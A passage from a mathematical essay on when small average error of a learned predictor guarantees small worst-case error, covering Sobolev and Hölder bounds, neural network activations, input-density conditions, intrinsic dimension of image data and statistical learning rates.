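The function exceeds 3 only within two billionths of the centre. Capping it at any height $H$ gives a Lipschitz error function with a maximum of $H$ and a mean squared gradient no larger than before. So $M$ cannot be bounded using only $\varepsilon$ and the mean squared gradient. The same function is a counterexample in every dimension $d\ge2$, even when the mean of the $d$-th power of the gradient is bounded.

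A higher power is enough. Return to the cone of height 1 and let its radius $w$ vary. The integral of the $p$-th power of its gradient is $v_d\,w^{d-p}$, which grows as the cone narrows if $p$ is above $d$. Morrey's lemma, which Molchanova and colleagues restate, turns this into a guarantee for all functions. If $G_p$ is the $p$-th root of that integral and $p>d$, then

$$|g(x)-g(x')| \;\le\; C\,G_p\,\|x-x'\|^{1-d/p}.$$

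This is a Hölder condition of order $1-d/p$. In ten dimensions, $p=20$ gives order $1/2$ and an exponent of $1/11$ on $\varepsilon$. As $p$ grows, the exponent rises toward the Lipschitz value of $1/6$. At $p=d$ the guarantee fails. Molchanova and colleagues exclude such borderline cases and point out that Nirenberg's original statement of the general inequality wrongly included them.

For an image classifier, $p$ would have to exceed 3,072, and an average of such a high power is close to the maximum. Estimating this average from random inputs does not help much either, because a sample that misses the steep region gives a small value for every $p$. The mean gradient norm that Finlay and colleagues measured therefore does not usefully limit the error between their test images.

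### Polynomials and other linear spaces

The loss of exponent disappears if the error function belongs to a fixed linear space with finitely many dimensions. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_N$ be an orthonormal basis of the space, meaning that under the input distribution each $\phi_j^2$ has mean 1 and each product of two different basis functions has mean 0. Writing $g=\sum_j a_j\phi_j$ gives $\varepsilon^2=\sum_j a_j^2$, and by Cauchy–Schwarz

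$$|g(x)| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^N \phi_j(x)^2}.$$

The largest value of the square root over the domain is the constant that links $M$ to $\varepsilon$. It is at least $\sqrt N$, because the sum under the root has mean $N$.

For polynomials of degree at most $m$ on $[0,1]$ with uniform inputs, the basis consists of rescaled Legendre polynomials. The one of degree $j$ reaches its largest size, $\sqrt{2j+1}$, at the ends of the interval. The sum of $2j+1$ from $j=0$ to $m$ is $(m+1)^2$, so

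$$M \;\le\; (m+1)\,\varepsilon,$$

and some polynomial attains this bound at an endpoint. For degree 10 the factor is 11 at the ends and 2.7 in the middle.

On the unit cube, products of these polynomials form the basis, and the worst input is a corner. If the degree in each coordinate is at most $m$, the constant is $(m+1)^d$, which is about a million for cubic polynomials in ten dimensions. Limiting the total degree makes the constant smaller. For total degree 1, it is $\sqrt{1+3d}$, or 5.6 in ten dimensions and 96 in 3,072. For total degree 2, these values rise to 22 and about 6,500. For a fixed dimension and a large total degree $m$, the constant grows roughly like $m^d$.

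If the error function has degree 1, an average error of 0.018 is enough to guarantee $M\le0.1$ everywhere on the ten-dimensional cube. With only a Lipschitz bound of $L=1$, the same guarantee required an average error of $6\times10^{-9}$. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a similar constant for linear regression, $\sqrt{d/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. They use it to explain why older methods such as splines and Fourier series often have good worst-case accuracy.

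The target must belong to the space as well. If some member of the space is within $\delta$ of the target everywhere, and $B$ is the constant for the space, then

$$M \;\le\; B\,\varepsilon + (B+1)\,\delta.$$

Adding basis functions can reduce $\delta$, but it cannot reduce $B$.

### Kernel spaces

Some infinite-dimensional spaces also allow a pointwise bound. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space is a space of functions with an inner product and a kernel $k(x,x')$ such that the inner product of any member $g$ with $k(x,\cdot)$ is $g(x)$. Cauchy–Schwarz immediately gives

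$$|g(x)| \;\le\; \|g\|_k\,\sqrt{k(x,x)},$$

where $\|g\|_k$ is the norm in the space. For the widely used Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x)=1$, so no pointwise error exceeds the norm of the error function.

This inequality does not contain $\varepsilon$. Training could reduce the average error while $\|g\|_k$ stays the same, and the bound would not improve. To bring in the average error, expand the kernel as $k(x,x')=\sum_j\lambda_j\phi_j(x)\phi_j(x')$ with the $\phi_j$ orthonormal under the input distribution and the positive weights $\lambda_j$ in decreasing order. Splitting the expansion of $g$ after $J$ terms gives

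$$|g(x)| \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{j\le J}\phi_j(x)^2} \;+\; \|g\|_k\sqrt{\sum_{j>J}\lambda_j\,\phi_j(x)^2}.$$

The first term is the finite-dimensional bound, and the second shrinks as $J$ grows. The Fourier proof uses the same split, with frequency in place of the index $j$. Sobolev spaces of order above $d/2$ are kernel spaces; at lower orders $k(x,x)$ would be infinite. Schütz and colleagues show that their inequality is exact for a function that is, up to scale, the kernel.

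### Why neural networks are different

Networks with a fixed number of parameters do not form a linear space, because the sum of two networks generally needs a larger network. No constant links $M$ to $\varepsilon$ for them, even for very small ones. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Three ReLU units are enough to build the triangular spike:

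$$g(x)=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5+w)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5-w)}{w}.$$

The ratio $M/\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{3/(2w)}$, which changing the weights can make as large as one likes.

A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, with kinks where the pieces meet. No matter how smooth the target is, the error function generally has these kinks too, so its order is at most 1 and the exponent on $\varepsilon$ stays at $2/(d+2)$. Ding and colleagues say this is why such networks can be slow to become accurate everywhere, and they recommend infinitely differentiable activations such as SiLU and GELU, which many recent language models use.

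An infinitely differentiable function can still have very large derivatives. SiLU multiplies its input by a number that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative at zero is 0.5. Multiplying the weights going into a SiLU unit by 1,000 and dividing the weight coming out by 1,000 leaves the range of its slopes unchanged, but it raises the second derivative at zero to 500 and makes the graph almost identical to that of ReLU. Each higher order of derivative gains another factor of 1,000. Smooth activations therefore help only if training keeps the weights, or at least the resulting derivatives, from growing too large.

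Ding and colleagues assume this control. Their guarantees cover networks whose Hölder norm of order $m$ is at most $(Am)^m$ for some fixed $A$ and every $m$. They support the assumption by proving that the derivatives of SiLU and GELU satisfy a bound of this form, and that some network close to the target satisfies a similar bound outside a region of arbitrarily small volume. But a narrow spike could lie in the excluded region, and proving that such a network exists does not show that training finds one with bounded derivatives.

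Even with the assumption, the constants can be very large. If $g$ obeys the same limit, the Hölder bound gives any exponent below 1, but an exponent of 0.99 in ten dimensions requires $s=495$. With $A=1$, the factor $(As)^{sd/(2s+d)}$ is then about $2\times10^{13}$.

Smoothness appears to have a smaller practical benefit in the simulations by Ding and colleagues than the exponents suggest. They trained small networks on a function of eight inputs and measured errors at 10,000 random points. In one setting with 2,048 training samples, the ReLU network had an average error of 0.29 and a largest error of 1.51. A SiLU network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, had an average error of 0.22 and a largest error of 1.01. The largest error was still 4.6 times the average for the smooth SiLU network, compared with 5.2 times for ReLU.

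### Conditions on the domain

The Sobolev bound above is for functions on all of space and contains only the highest derivatives. That form is false on a bounded domain. If the error is 0.01 at every input, all its derivatives are zero, so the right-hand side would be zero even though the error is not.

Adding a separate term for the average error repairs the bound. *The Cauchy problem for the fast p-Laplacian evolution equation* (2021) does this for Hölder orders below 1. On a ball of radius $R$, the extra term is a constant times the L2 norm divided by $R^{d/2}$, and on the whole space it disappears. Using the full norm, which includes the size of $g$ itself, also repairs the bound. In the Hölder proof, $A$ is then at least $M$ and hence at least $\varepsilon$, so the radius $(\varepsilon/A)^{2/(2s+d)}$ never exceeds 1 and the neighbourhood fits in the unit cube.

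For Sobolev norms, the standard method is to extend $g$ smoothly beyond the domain and apply the whole-space inequality to the extension. Frank, Koskela and Mishra (2026), in *Sobolev extensions, interpolation inequalities and consequences*, point out that applying this method directly gives only a sum, $M \le C(A+\varepsilon)$, where $A$ is now the Sobolev norm. This bound doesn't show that $M$ is small when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the $A$ term remains. On the whole space, rescaling the input turns the sum into a product, but rescaling a bounded domain changes the domain.

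They prove that the product form nevertheless holds on every domain that allows such extensions, with the full first-order norm and the same exponents as on the whole of space. These domains include the unit cube and all bounded domains whose boundary is locally the graph of a Lipschitz function. A bound on $M$ again requires the power $p$ of the gradient to exceed $d$. If the mean of $g$ is subtracted first, the gradient alone can replace the full norm. The constant still depends on the domain. *Asymptotic expansions and extremals for the critical Sobolev and Gagliardo-Nirenberg inequalities* (2010) reports that on bounded domains the best constant sometimes equals the whole-space value and sometimes is strictly larger.

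If a domain allows extensions, every ball centered in it with radius up to 1 has at least a fixed fraction of its volume inside the domain, which rules out arbitrarily thin outward tips. On the cube this fraction is $2^{-d}$, from the corners. The region between the horizontal axis and the curve $y=x^2$, for $x$ from 0 to 1, violates the condition at its tip, where a ball of radius $\rho$ contains an area of only about $\rho^3/3$. With uniform inputs, a Lipschitz cone at that tip has a squared average error proportional to $M^5/L^3$, so the exponent on $\varepsilon$ is $2/5$, as on a three-dimensional cube, instead of the $1/2$ that holds on a square.

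## What the input distribution must supply

The proofs so far use the density bound $c$ only to show that a small ball around the worst input has enough probability. That probability, the local mass, can replace $c$. The guarantee then varies from input to input and also covers distributions whose density comes arbitrarily close to zero or that have no density at all.

### A guarantee for each input

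Write $B(x,r)$ for the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Nakano's shortcut works at any input $x$: count only the ball of radius $|g(x)|/(2L)$, where the error is at least $|g(x)|/2$. This gives

$$|g(x)|^2\;P\!\left(B\!\left(x,\tfrac{|g(x)|}{2L}\right)\right)\;\le\;4\varepsilon^2.$$

If we replace $|g(x)|$ with a larger number, the left-hand side does not decrease. Let $M(x)$ be the largest $m$ such that $m^2\,P(B(x,m/(2L)))\le 4\varepsilon^2$. Then $|g(x)|\le M(x)$.

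For example, let the inputs be single numbers from a standard Gaussian (bell curve), with $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$. The guarantee $M(x)$ is 0.022 at the centre, 0.097 at $x=3$ and 1.04 at $x=5$. If the answers are probabilities, errors can't exceed 1, so the small average error gives a user a tight bound at the centre but no information at $x=5$.

The inequality also applies to distributions without a density, such as one over a finite list of questions. If a single input has probability $q$, its error is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$, however steep the error function is.

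### How local mass sets the exponent

Suppose first that the density is at least $c$ and the ball lies inside the domain. Its probability is then at least $c\,v_d r^d$, and

$$M(x)^{d+2}\;\le\;\frac{2^{d+2}}{c\,v_d}\,L^d\varepsilon^2.$$

After taking the root, this is less than twice the cone bound in every dimension.

If the density varies by orders of magnitude but is nearly constant within each ball, its local value $p(x)$ replaces $c$, and $M(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)^{-1/(d+2)}$. A density 1,000 times lower makes $M(x)$ 10 times larger in one dimension but only 1.8 times larger in ten. *Local convergence rates of the nonparametric least squares estimator* (Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov, 2022) proves a local error rate for least squares in which the one-dimensional power, $1/3$, also appears.

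However, the density at an input can be a poor guide to the probability mass around it. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate the density of 64 by 64 pixel greyscale photographs from ImageNet. The highest and lowest estimated densities among the test images differed by a factor of about $10^{14{,}000}$. If each density were constant over its ball, $M(x)$ would be about 2,600 times larger at the least likely image than at the most likely one. But likely images fill very little of the volume around the highest-density images, which typically show small objects on a blank background. Guth and colleagues conclude that the two effects nearly cancel, so the regions around high-density and low-density images have probabilities of the same order.

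A density can also fall to zero at a point $x_0$. If it is close to $A\,\|x-x_0\|^\alpha$ nearby, summing over spherical shells gives

$$P(B(x_0,r))\;\approx\;\frac{A\,d\,v_d}{d+\alpha}\;r^{d+\alpha},$$

and the exponent on $\varepsilon$ becomes $2/(d+\alpha+2)$, as if the domain had $\alpha$ more dimensions. Take the density $2x$ on $[0,1]$, with $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$. The guarantee is 0.0034 at $x=1$ and 0.02 at $x=0$.

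If the input density vanishes faster than every power of the distance to a point, the error bound at that point shrinks more slowly than any positive power of $\varepsilon$. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov give the example $x^{-2}e^{1-1/x}$ on $[0,1]$, for which the interval from 0 to $r$ has probability $e^{1-1/r}$. With $L=1$, cutting $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers the error bound at $x=0$ only from 0.31 to 0.09.

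Suppose all inputs lie on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface inside the $d$-dimensional space, with a density of at least $c$ per unit of $k$-dimensional volume. A small ball of radius $r$ around a point on the surface then has a probability of at least roughly $c\,v_k r^k$, and the exponent is $2/(k+2)$, which doesn't depend on $d$. For points on the surface, $L$ only has to limit how fast the error changes along the surface.

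### Conditions from statistics

Researchers who prove learning rates make similar assumptions, because an estimator also needs samples near each input. Imaizumi requires a density of at least $c$ on the whole cube. No distribution can have a density of at least $c$ everywhere on a space of infinite volume, because its total probability would exceed 1. A Gaussian's density, for example, tends to zero far from the centre.

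Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov use a doubling condition instead. For some constant $D$, doubling the radius of any ball centred in the domain multiplies its probability by at most $D$. This is enough for the conversion. If $R$ is the domain's diameter, a ball of radius $r$ covers the whole domain after at most $\log_2(R/r)+1$ doublings, so

$$P(B(x,r))\;\ge\;\frac1D\left(\frac rR\right)^{\log_2 D}.$$

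The number $\log_2 D$ plays the role of the dimension. For uniform inputs on the cube, $D=2^d$, so $\log_2 D=d$ and the exponent is the usual one. Densities that vanish like a power satisfy the condition. Distributions with gaps do not, because a ball inside a gap has probability zero while a larger ball around the same centre has positive probability. The density $x^{-2}e^{1-1/x}$ also fails, because doubling a small radius $r$ around 0 multiplies the probability by $e^{1/(2r)}$, which grows without bound as $r$ shrinks.

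In classification theory, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) defines the strong density assumption. The density must lie between two positive constants on the support and be zero elsewhere. The support must be bounded, and every small ball centred in the support must have at least a fixed fraction of its volume inside the support. As in the previous section, this last requirement excludes thin outward tips. Audibert and Tsybakov illustrate it with the set where $\sum_j|x_j|^q\le1$, which meets the requirement for $q\ge1$ but not for $q<1$, when the set is a star with needle-like points. Their mild density assumption drops the positive lower bound on the density, so it does not guarantee a minimum probability mass near each point.

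Gadat, Klein and Marteau (2014), in *Classification with the nearest neighbor rule in general finite dimensional spaces*, let the required mass depend on the density at each input:

$$P(B(x,r))\;\ge\;\kappa\,p(x)\,r^d\quad\text{for all } r\le r_0.$$

This minimal mass assumption turns the formula with $p(x)$ into a rigorous bound, with $\kappa$ in place of $v_d$, as long as the radius $M(x)/(2L)$ is at most $r_0$. Gaussian distributions satisfy it because the higher density in the half of the ball nearer the centre compensates for the lower density in the other half. Gadat and colleagues prove that the minimal mass assumption is equivalent to the strong density assumption when the density has a positive lower bound. The minimal mass assumption fails for a density with ever narrower peaks far out in its tail, since the density at the top of a peak is high but a ball of fixed radius around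 it contains little probability.

| Condition | Density falls to zero at a point | Gap in the domain | Gaussian on the whole space | Data on a lower-dimensional surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of at least $c$ | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Doubling | allowed if it falls like a power | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Strong density | excluded | allowed | excluded | excluded |
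| Minimal mass | allowed, with no guarantee at that point | allowed | allowed | excluded |

The last column changes if we measure volume along the surface and consider only balls centred on it. A uniform distribution on a sphere then meets all four conditions, with $k$ in place of $d$.

For classification on an unbounded space, Gadat and colleagues also need a limit on how much probability lies where the density is low. They prove that if either this limit or the minimal mass assumption is missing, no classifier can approach the lowest possible error rate uniformly over the distributions that the other assumptions allow. The conversion from average to pointwise error needs no such limit, because Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of large errors under any distribution.

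### The intrinsic dimension of images

Among these cases, data on a surface offers the most hope for images, since $k$ may be far below the number of pixels. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated $k$ from the distances between neighbouring images. In a $k$-dimensional neighbourhood of roughly constant density, the number of samples within distance $r$ grows like $r^k$. If the $j$-th nearest neighbour of an image lies at distance $T_j$, its $K$ nearest neighbours give the estimate

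$$\hat k=\left[\frac1{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{T_K}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

When $k$ is large, the $K$-th neighbour is barely farther away than the first, so the logarithms are small. To combine results across images, Pope and colleagues averaged the bracketed quantity before inverting it. They tested the method on pictures from an image generator with all but 10 of its random inputs fixed, and the estimates settled near 10.

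"The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" estimates, using 3 to 20 neighbours, an intrinsic dimension of 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each. The next table converts these estimates into guarantees. Its last column assumes that inputs are uniform on a flat surface with a $k$-dimensional volume of 1, that $L=1$, and that the largest error is away from the edge.

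| $k$ | Where it appears | Exponent of $\varepsilon$ | Fall in $\varepsilon$ that halves $M$ | $\varepsilon$ needed for $M=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | lowest for MNIST | 0.22 | 23 times | $10^{-5}$ |
| 13 | highest for MNIST, lowest for CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 181 times | $3\times10^{-9}$ |
| 26 | highest for CIFAR-10, lowest for ImageNet | 0.071 | 16,384 times | $10^{-17}$ |
| 43 | highest for ImageNet | 0.044 | 5.9 million times | $10^{-29}$ |

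With all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as dimensions, the required $\varepsilon$ was $10^{-3273}$. The low dimension estimates remove thousands of orders of magnitude, but the targets for photographs are still too small to achieve. Making a 26-dimensional surface ten times as long in every direction lowers the input density by a factor of $10^{26}$, so $\varepsilon$ must be $10^{13}$ times smaller.

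These estimates of intrinsic dimension are uncertain. *MGPO* (2026), a paper on condensing image data sets, still uses the range of 26 to 43 for ImageNet and adds that a single class typically has a lower dimension. For MNIST, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports a consensus of 8 to 11 but notes that nobody knows the true value and that noise can change the estimate at different scales. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to 6,742 images of the digit 1. Seven gave values between 7.9 and 15.4, and the eighth gave 84.7.

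Estimates of intrinsic dimension can err in either direction. Noise pushes them up towards the number of pixels. In high dimensions, methods that rely on neighbour distances tend to underestimate, because the nearest neighbours are no longer close. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, show that differences in amplitude between samples, which in photographs come from contrast, can also cause large underestimates. On synthetic data with 70 true dimensions and varying amplitude, a leading method that combines distances and angles gave 22.8 before they corrected for the effect of amplitude on the angles, and 66.7 after. If the ImageNet figures were too low by the same factor as the uncorrected estimate, $k$ would be between 80 and 132 and the exponent at most 0.024.

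A single $k$ may also fail to describe a whole data set. Guth and colleagues measured the dimension around individual images by adding noise and checking how much of it an ideal denoiser would fail to remove. The noise that remains lies along directions in which other likely images exist. Over a wide range of noise levels, they found almost every dimension from 0 to the full 4,096, with low values for simple images and nearly full ones for dense textures. Those noise levels move an image by roughly 0.002 to 6, a range that includes 0.05, the radius $M(x)/(2L)$ for a guarantee of 0.1 with $L=1$. A textured image would therefore get almost no benefit from a low average dimension. These figures depend on a learned density, but they agree with the other evidence that $k$ varies with scale.

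Pope and colleagues found that networks need more training images to reach a given test error when $k$ is larger, while enlarging the images has little effect. This is evidence that $k$ is the relevant dimension for average error, but they did not measure the largest error.

### Inputs away from the data

The exponent $2/(k+2)$ applies only on the surface, which occupies none of the volume of the surrounding space if $k<d$. Let $x$ be an input at distance $\delta$ from the support and let $x'$ be the nearest point of the support. The Lipschitz condition gives

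$$|g(x)|\;\le\;|g(x')|+L\delta\;\le\;M(x')+L\delta.$$

A smaller average error reduces only $M(x')$. It cannot reduce $L\delta$, because the error can be zero on the whole support and still rise with slope $L$ away from it, like the earlier straight-line error. Low intrinsic dimension therefore helps on the data surface, but only smoothness limits how much the error grows away from it. For inputs off the surface, $L$ must also bound slopes that point away from it, which the training data do not constrain.

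Small changes to each value of an image can add up to a large $\delta$. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3072 values, and shifting each by 8 of its 255 brightness steps, directly away from the surface, gives $\delta = \frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.7$. To keep $L\delta$ below 0.1, $L$ must then be less than 0.058.

Real images contain some noise, so they probably lie near a surface rather than exactly on it. If $\sigma$ is their typical distance from the surface, the probability that an input falls in a ball of radius $r$ grows roughly like $r^k$ for radii well above $\sigma$ and like $r^d$ for radii well below. As $\varepsilon$ falls, the error bound near the surface shrinks at the faster rate until it reaches about $2L\sigma$. After that it barely shrinks, because the exponent drops to $2/(d+2)$.

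### Checking the condition from samples

A developer usually has samples from the input distribution but no formula for its density. In high dimensions, samples cannot establish a density lower bound. For example, one distribution might be uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube, and another uniform except for an empty ball of radius 0.1. Under the first, a sample lands in that ball with a probability of about one in four billion, so there is a 99.97% chance that a million samples all miss it. If they do, a developer cannot tell from the data which distribution produced them, even though the first has $c=1$ and the second has no positive $c$. *An adaptive multiclass nearest neighbor classifier* (2018) describes the same difficulty for classification, since a neighbourhood may contain no samples where the density approaches zero.

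More samples help slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the largest distance from a point of a $k$-dimensional surface to the nearest of $n$ samples shrinks like $n^{-1/k}$. For ImageNet, with $k$ between 26 and 43, going from 200 to 1,300 images per class reduces this distance by only 4% to 7%. (*MGPO* makes the same comparison and prints ratios of 1.07 to 1.13, but its formula gives 1.04 to 1.07.)

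However, a hole that small does limited damage. By the off-support bound, an empty ball of radius 0.1 adds at most $0.1L$ to the error at its centre. The conversion needs enough mass at a useful radius, and a developer can estimate the mass of any fixed ball in any dimension by counting the samples inside it. If the ball of radius $r$ around $x$ has probability $q$, the neighbourhood argument gives

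$$|g(x)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt q}+Lr.$$

Of a million uniform samples in the ten-dimensional cube, about 100 lie within 0.36 of the centre, so we can estimate $q\approx0.0001$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the error at the centre is then at most about $0.1+0.36L$. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical sample lies 16 from the centre, and the closest 100 lie within about 15.5. The estimate of $q$ is just as reliable, but the bound becomes about $0.1+15.5L$.

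In one dimension, Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov prove that counting sample points gives an accurate estimate of a local radius at every input simultaneously. The radius at $x$ is the $t$ for which $t^2$ times the probability of the interval $[x-t,x+t]$ equals $(\log n)/n$. The ratio of the estimated radius to the true one approaches 1 uniformly over $x$ as the sample size $n$ grows. Their proof assumes a bounded density and the doubling condition, which rules out undetected gaps by assumption.

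A learned density model can fit its data well and still be wrong about the true density. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images and found that both assigned nearly the same density to each image. They note that the networks could still share a bias, and they do not prove that a low training loss makes the density accurate. Their model gives every possible image a positive density by construction, so it cannot be used to find regions where the true density is zero.

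## Whether learning from samples reaches pointwise accuracy

The conversion takes the average error $\varepsilon$ as given, but a developer starts with $n$ samples, each an input with a noisy answer, and wants to know how fast the largest error $M$ falls as $n$ grows. The developer can bound $\varepsilon$ in terms of $n$ and then convert that into a bound on $M$. Analysing $M$ directly often gives a much tighter bound, but for neural networks the direct results require strong assumptions about the target or the training.

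### The best possible rates

In 1982 Charles Stone determined the best error rates that a method can guarantee for all targets satisfying a Hölder condition of order $s$ on the unit cube. If the input density lies between two positive constants, the best rate is $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ for the average error and $(\log n/n)^{s/(2s+d)}$ for the largest error. Apart from the logarithm, the largest error can fall as fast as the average error.

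Local averaging shows why the error at the worst input shrinks at the average rate, up to a logarithm. For $s\le1$, this method predicts the answer at $x$ by averaging the answers of all samples within a distance $h$. There are about $nh^d$ of them, so averaging leaves noise of about $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$, and the target varies by about $h^s$ over the ball. The two errors balance at $h=n^{-1/(2s+d)}$, which gives the average rate. The same calculation holds at every input, so the error is spread fairly evenly over the cube. The logarithm is there because, among many separate balls, the noise will be unusually large in a few.

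The conversion gives a much slower rate than Stone's. For a Lipschitz target in one dimension, the best average error shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$. The conversion raises this to the power $2/3$, giving $n^{-2/9}$. With a million samples, and ignoring constants, the average error is 0.01, the converted bound on the largest error $M$ is 0.046, and Stone's rate for $M$ is 0.024. The gap widens with dimension: in ten dimensions, the average rate is $n^{-1/12}$ and the converted rate is $n^{-1/72}$. Halving $M$ then takes about 4,000 times as many samples at Stone's rate (ignoring the logarithm) and about $5\times10^{21}$ times as many at the converted rate.

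The difference arises because the conversion allows for all of the average error to be concentrated in one peak, which local averaging doesn't produce. But Stone's theorem guarantees only that some method reaches the optimal rate. Adding a narrow cone to a good estimate can leave its average error optimal but make its largest error suboptimal, so each training method needs its own analysis.

### Least squares in one dimension

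Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov analyse a method for inputs in $[0,1]$. Among all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, it picks one with the smallest sum of squared errors on the samples. Standard software can solve this convex problem. The sum resembles an average error and puts no special weight on any one input.

They nevertheless prove a bound at every input. With probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows, the error at every $x$ is at most a constant $K$ times $t_n(x)$, where $t=t_n(x)$ solves

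$$t^2\,P([x-t,\,x+t]) \;=\; \frac{\log n}{n}.$$

The bound $t_n(x)$ is the local radius from the previous section, which a developer can estimate by counting samples. If the density $p$ is smooth enough and not too small, $t_n(x)$ is close to $(\log n/(n\,p(x)))^{1/3}$. The product $n\,p(x)$ acts as a local sample size, so an input where the density is one eighth as high gets a bound twice as large. For bounded densities, there is also a proof that no other method can improve on $t_n(x)$ by more than a constant factor.

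The equation for $t_n(x)$ is nearly the one that defined the guarantee $M(x)$: with $L=1$, replacing $\varepsilon^2$ with $(\log n)/n$ makes $M(x)$ exactly $2t_n(x)$. For a million samples, this replacement sets the average error to 0.0037, although the real average error is about 0.01. The improvement comes from dividing the mean squared error among neighbourhoods. There are about $n^{1/3}$ separate intervals of width $n^{-1/3}$, and if each contributes about $1/n$, the total is $n^{-2/3}$. The conversion has to allow for a single interval holding the whole total, but for least squares, the proof shows that one interval can hold only about $(\log n)/n$.

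The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the estimate $\hat f$ is wrong by more than $Kt$ at some input $x^*$, with $t=t_n(x^*)$. Construct a function $h$ that equals $\hat f$ except near $x^*$, where it moves towards the target, so that at every sample $h$ lies between $\hat f$ and $f^*$. Let $\xi_i$ be the noise in the $i$-th answer. Since $\hat f$ has the smallest sum of squares, $h$ cannot fit the samples better, and expanding the squares gives

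$$\sum_i\left(\hat f(X_i)-h(X_i)\right)^2 \;\le\; 2\sum_i \xi_i\left(\hat f(X_i)-h(X_i)\right).$$

Suppose also that $\hat f$ and $h$ differ by more than $Kt$ at $x^*$. The difference $\hat f-h$ has a slope of at most 2, so for $K\ge4$ the two functions still differ by more than $Kt/2$ everywhere within a distance $t$ of $x^*$. By the definition of $t$, that interval contains about $(\log n)/t^2$ samples, so the left-hand side is at least about $\frac{K^2}{4}\log n$.

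The right-hand side measures how well the difference lines up with the noise. A function with bounded slope that is zero outside a short interval can take few shapes, so it cannot match the noise closely. Schmidt-Hieber and Zamolodtchikov use this to show that the left-hand side is at most a multiple of $K^{2/3}\log n$. The two bounds cannot both hold when $K$ is large, so an error of that size cannot occur.

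Constructing $h$ is the hard part, because $h$ must also have a slope of at most 1. On small neighbourhoods, $\hat f$ typically has a slope of exactly 1 already, since otherwise a small change would fit the noise better. The theorem therefore requires the target's slope to be at most $1-\delta$ for some fixed $\delta>0$, and $K$ grows as $\delta$ shrinks. It also requires the doubling condition on the inputs.

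A pointwise bound is also useful when the distribution of inputs changes. Suppose one hospital trains a predictor on its patients and a second hospital uses it. The second hospital's mean squared error is at most $K^2$ times the average of $t_n(x)^2$ over its patients. If the training density is $2x$ and the second hospital's inputs are uniform, this average still falls like $n^{-2/3}$, up to logarithms. If the training density is instead $4x^3$, which puts far fewer samples near 0, the average falls only like $n^{-1/2}$.

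The theorem covers some neural networks. Joining the fitted values at the samples with straight lines gives another function with the same training loss and a slope of at most 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent this function. However, training would have to find the global minimum while keeping every slope below a known limit, which ordinary training does not do. The proof also covers only one input coordinate.

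### Deep networks and adversarial training

Older methods for inputs with many dimensions, such as splines and wavelets, predict with a weighted sum $\sum_j w_j\psi_j(x)$ of basis functions. Weights fitted by least squares are linear in the observed answers, so noise changes the prediction at $x$ by a weighted sum of the noise terms. A statistician can calculate the typical size of this change at each $x$ and bound its maximum over a fine grid.

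A deep network does not have this form. Its last layer computes a weighted sum, but training uses the same noisy answers to choose both the weights and the functions being summed. Imaizumi points out that the existing analysis of the largest error therefore does not apply to deep networks, so he changes the training objective.

His starting point is adversarial training, which researchers developed to defend image classifiers against tiny changes to their inputs. It penalizes the worst error within a distance $h$ of each sample:

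$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|x'-X_i\|_\infty\le h}\left(Y_i-f(x')\right)^2.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any coordinate. The objective compares $f(x')$ with $Y_i$, the answer observed at $X_i$, so it penalizes even the true target $f^*$ for changing between $X_i$ and $x'$. If it compared $f(x')$ with the correct answer $f^*(x')$ instead, its expected value would limit the largest error, by the $h^dM^2$ bound described earlier.

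For example, let $f^*(x)=x$ with uniform inputs on $[0,1]$, let the noise be $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ with equal probability, and take $h=0.1$, allowing moved inputs to fall slightly outside the interval. The true line has an expected adversarial loss of 0.36. A line through the same midpoint with a slope of 0.36 has a loss of 0.32, the lowest for any straight line. With unlimited data, adversarial training over straight lines would produce this flatter line, which is wrong by 0.32 at both ends of the interval. Imaizumi proves that plain adversarial training can be inconsistent, meaning that its error may not approach zero as the number of samples grows.

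His correction adds a preprocessing step that estimates the answer at every input with a simpler method, such as nearest neighbours or kernel smoothing. Adversarial training then compares $f(x')$ with this estimate at $x'$ instead of with $Y_i$. If the preliminary estimate is suitable, the network's largest error falls at the optimal rate for Hölder targets.

Imaizumi's theorem depends heavily on the preliminary estimate. As Ding and colleagues note, this estimate must be uniformly consistent, so its largest error must already approach zero. The network then learns to imitate a predictor that is accurate at every input. The theorem shows that a deep network can preserve pointwise accuracy, but a developer who has such an estimate could also use it directly. It does not show that ordinary training on noisy answers would reach the same accuracy.

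### Peaks between the samples

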